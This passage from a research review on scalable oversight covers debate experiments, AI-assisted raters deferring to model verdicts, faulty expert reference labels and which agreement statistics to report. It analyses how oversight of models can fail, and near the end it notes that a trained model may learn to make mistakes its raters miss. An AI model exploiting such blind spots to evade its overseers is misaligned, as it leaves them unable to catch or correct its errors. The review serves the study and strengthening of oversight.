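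Someone must also combine the judgments of the parts into a judgment of the whole. The online version of the paper on safety research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argues that no existing method combines correlated evidence well. Suppose a plan has even odds of being safe and passes five checks, each four times as likely to pass a safe plan as an unsafe one. If the checks are independent, the odds that the plan is safe rise to 1,024 to 1. If all five rely on the same doubtful measurement, the odds may be no better than 4 to 1. Raters could agree perfectly on every check in either case.

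### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less picks one. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19.

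| Experiment | Help for human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The benefit of debate is probably smaller than the 16-point gain in the first row. With two options, a group that starts at 41% would rise to about 50% just by guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. But accuracy after debate was 61.3% when the researchers included judges from another part of the study, which is better evidence of a real benefit.

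Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily bring higher agreement, because judges who are mostly wrong can agree with each other as often as judges who are mostly right. If judges made independent errors at the same rate on every question, two of them would agree 52% of the time at 41.3% accuracy and 51% of the time at 57.6% accuracy.

Discussion among judges can have the opposite effect, raising agreement without improving accuracy. People in Carro and colleagues' study were right 63.0% of the time after a debate and 62.2% after then discussing it in small groups. The study also used panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each given either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Copies with true beliefs were right 97.1% of the time after the debate and 84.7% after discussion, while copies with false beliefs went from 3.9% to 15.3%. The copies moved closer together, but their average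 accuracy was still about 50%.

Requiring these panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed models and personas showed the reverse pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%.

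Separate votes avoid this pressure to conform. Majority votes among Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Individual judges were already right 61.3% of the time before their votes were combined, so most of the improvement came from the debate, although the researchers describe voting as producing the largest gains.

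Weaker models are not yet a dependable substitute for human judges. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but the other four commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance.

### Evidence, critiques and verdicts from a model

A model can also help a rater by finding evidence, explaining possible errors or suggesting a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested combinations of these kinds of help on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the overall benefit. Raters who saw everything except the AI's confidence were right 86% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, but did significantly worse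 than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

Showing raters evidence alone raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. But in a later round, when practice had made the raters more accurate, evidence no longer helped, and the full display with confidence scores lowered their accuracy.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people could question a model that they knew was right most of the time. Each person answered four hard questions, and the model's initial answer was wrong for exactly one of them. People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's initial answer. In the 192 cases where that answer was wrong, people chose the right answer only 72 times, and in 20 of those the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

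Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall gain was not significantly larger than the other group's. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them.

Confidence is an uncertain guide to which judgements to trust. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

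### How shared advice creates shared mistakes

Advice from a model can make raters more accurate on average but worse at catching the model's errors, which is the main purpose of oversight. Suppose two raters each have a 75% chance of being right on any question, and the model is right 88% of the time. The raters first work independently, then both adopt the model's verdict on the same randomly chosen half of the items.

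| Measure | Working alone | Adopting half the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 62.5% | 81% |
| One rater is right | 75% | 81.5% |
| Both raters miss an error by the model | 6% | 53% |

The last row is the one that matters if the raters' job is to find where the model fails. A team that looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the advice had worked.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people to label themes in conversations about health and local issues. People who saw a language model's suggestions often took them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but were no faster. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade language models, the models scored higher, but only because the labels had moved closer to the models' answers.

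The effect is less clear in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025). Eighteen people marked events in surveillance-style videos, and suggestions from a model cut their average time by 23%. People agreed more with one another when they had suggestions, but their match to a group consensus was about the same with or without them, at 0.64. Most of the change may have come from more consistent start and end times, which would be harmless. However, the consensus included each person's own labels, so the comparison could miss a shared mistake.

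Keeping human and model judgements separate is safer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, and suggests combining separate human and model labels instead. Jain and colleagues combined them by using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the majority verdict of human raters when it wasn't. Accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and rose to 91.3% when the human raters also saw evidence.

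### When the model knows more than the rater

Even experts' reference answers can be wrong when the AI answer being graded is right. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, was at first marked wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions to these problems, they found subtle errors. The agent's final score was 49 out of 50.

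Each faulty solution would have lowered a correct agent's score by two percentage points. The physicists found these errors because the agent's answers differed from theirs, so a mistake that both had made could have gone unnoticed. A program compared only the numerical answers, so outcome labels can be noisy even when the checking is automatic. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems whose wording allowed different conventions, and had to accept more than one answer. A second opinion on every solution would have been expensive, because few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

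When a model is much better than its raters, most disagreements are the raters' mistakes. Suppose a model judges 98% of steps correctly and a rater 85%, with independent errors. They disagree on 16.4% of steps, and the model is right in about nine out of ten of those cases, so automatically siding with the rater would be a bad rule. But these disagreements include 85% of the model's errors, which makes them worth an expert's review. This advantage disappears if the rater makes the same errors as the model.

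Some early success with human oversight may have depended on people knowing things that models didn't. Recchia and colleagues reached this conclusion after reanalyzing the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people alone or the model alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate held up best.

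Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-examined MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can calculate clinical scores from patient notes. Errors here came from older language models, which had extracted the facts behind the reference labels. In one case, a hemoglobin value was recorded as the patient's albumin, giving a physically impossible level. An AI audit flagged 26.6% of the 1,047 test labels. A separate recalculation, in which the AI didn't see the original labels, put at least 27.3% in doubt.

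Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 cases where the original and recalculated labels differed sharply. Their answers matched 37 of the recalculated labels and 10 of the originals. These were the most disputed cases, so the overall accuracy of the original labels was much higher than 10 out of 50. Only one physician judged each case, so it is unknown how often two would have agreed. Some cases had no single right answer, because the notes covered several visits or guidelines differed. For instance, the factor for converting a high dose of methadone could be 12 or 4.7, depending on the guideline.

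Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a model. The copy trained on the original labels scored 62.6% on the test, and the one trained on recalculated labels scored 71.4%. The test used recalculated labels as the correct answers for both copies, so the second may have scored higher partly because it learned to imitate the AI that produced them. The physicians' answers are better evidence that the recalculated labels were more accurate.

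### Which figures an oversight scheme should report

A single agreement figure can be misleading even when it is correct. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed 25 traces to check a model's labels. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7%. The prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.853 is only the 92.6% expressed on a different scale.

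The higher agreement with the model doesn't show that its labels were as good as the experts'. If each expert independently departed from the model on 4.3% of yes-or-no labels, each would agree with the model on 95.7% of labels, but two experts would agree with each other on only about 92%. This gap would appear if the model was always right and the experts made occasional mistakes, but also if the experts saw the model's labels and accepted most of them without checking.

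Reports should also distinguish agreement with a majority vote from agreement with individual raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that replacing individual human labels with majority labels raised agreement between people and models by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha, although the individual judgements had not changed. A majority vote can also overrule a reasonable minority reading.

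*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two error rates that a plain accuracy figure combines: how often a check would pass a false claim even if a person carried it out correctly, and how often people carry it out incorrectly. If these rates are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time. Better training for raters can lower only the second rate.

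An oversight scheme should therefore report at least the following:

- The full table of labels from raters who worked separately, before any discussion or exclusions, with percent agreement, kappa and the agreement on "incorrect" alone.
- Agreement on whether a trace is flawed and, separately, on which step is wrong.
- The same figures with and without a model's help, from comparable raters and traces.
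- Accuracy on cases with independently established answers, split by whether the model was right or wrong.
- How often several raters made the same mistake on those cases, compared with what independent errors would produce.
- The number of traces and raters excluded, and the number of reference answers that changed on review.

The cases with known answers should include traces from the model after training, because it may have learned to make mistakes that its raters miss. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of cases where the model, the raters and the reference answer all agree. If they recheck only disagreements, as in the physics and medical benchmarks, they won't find errors that all three share.
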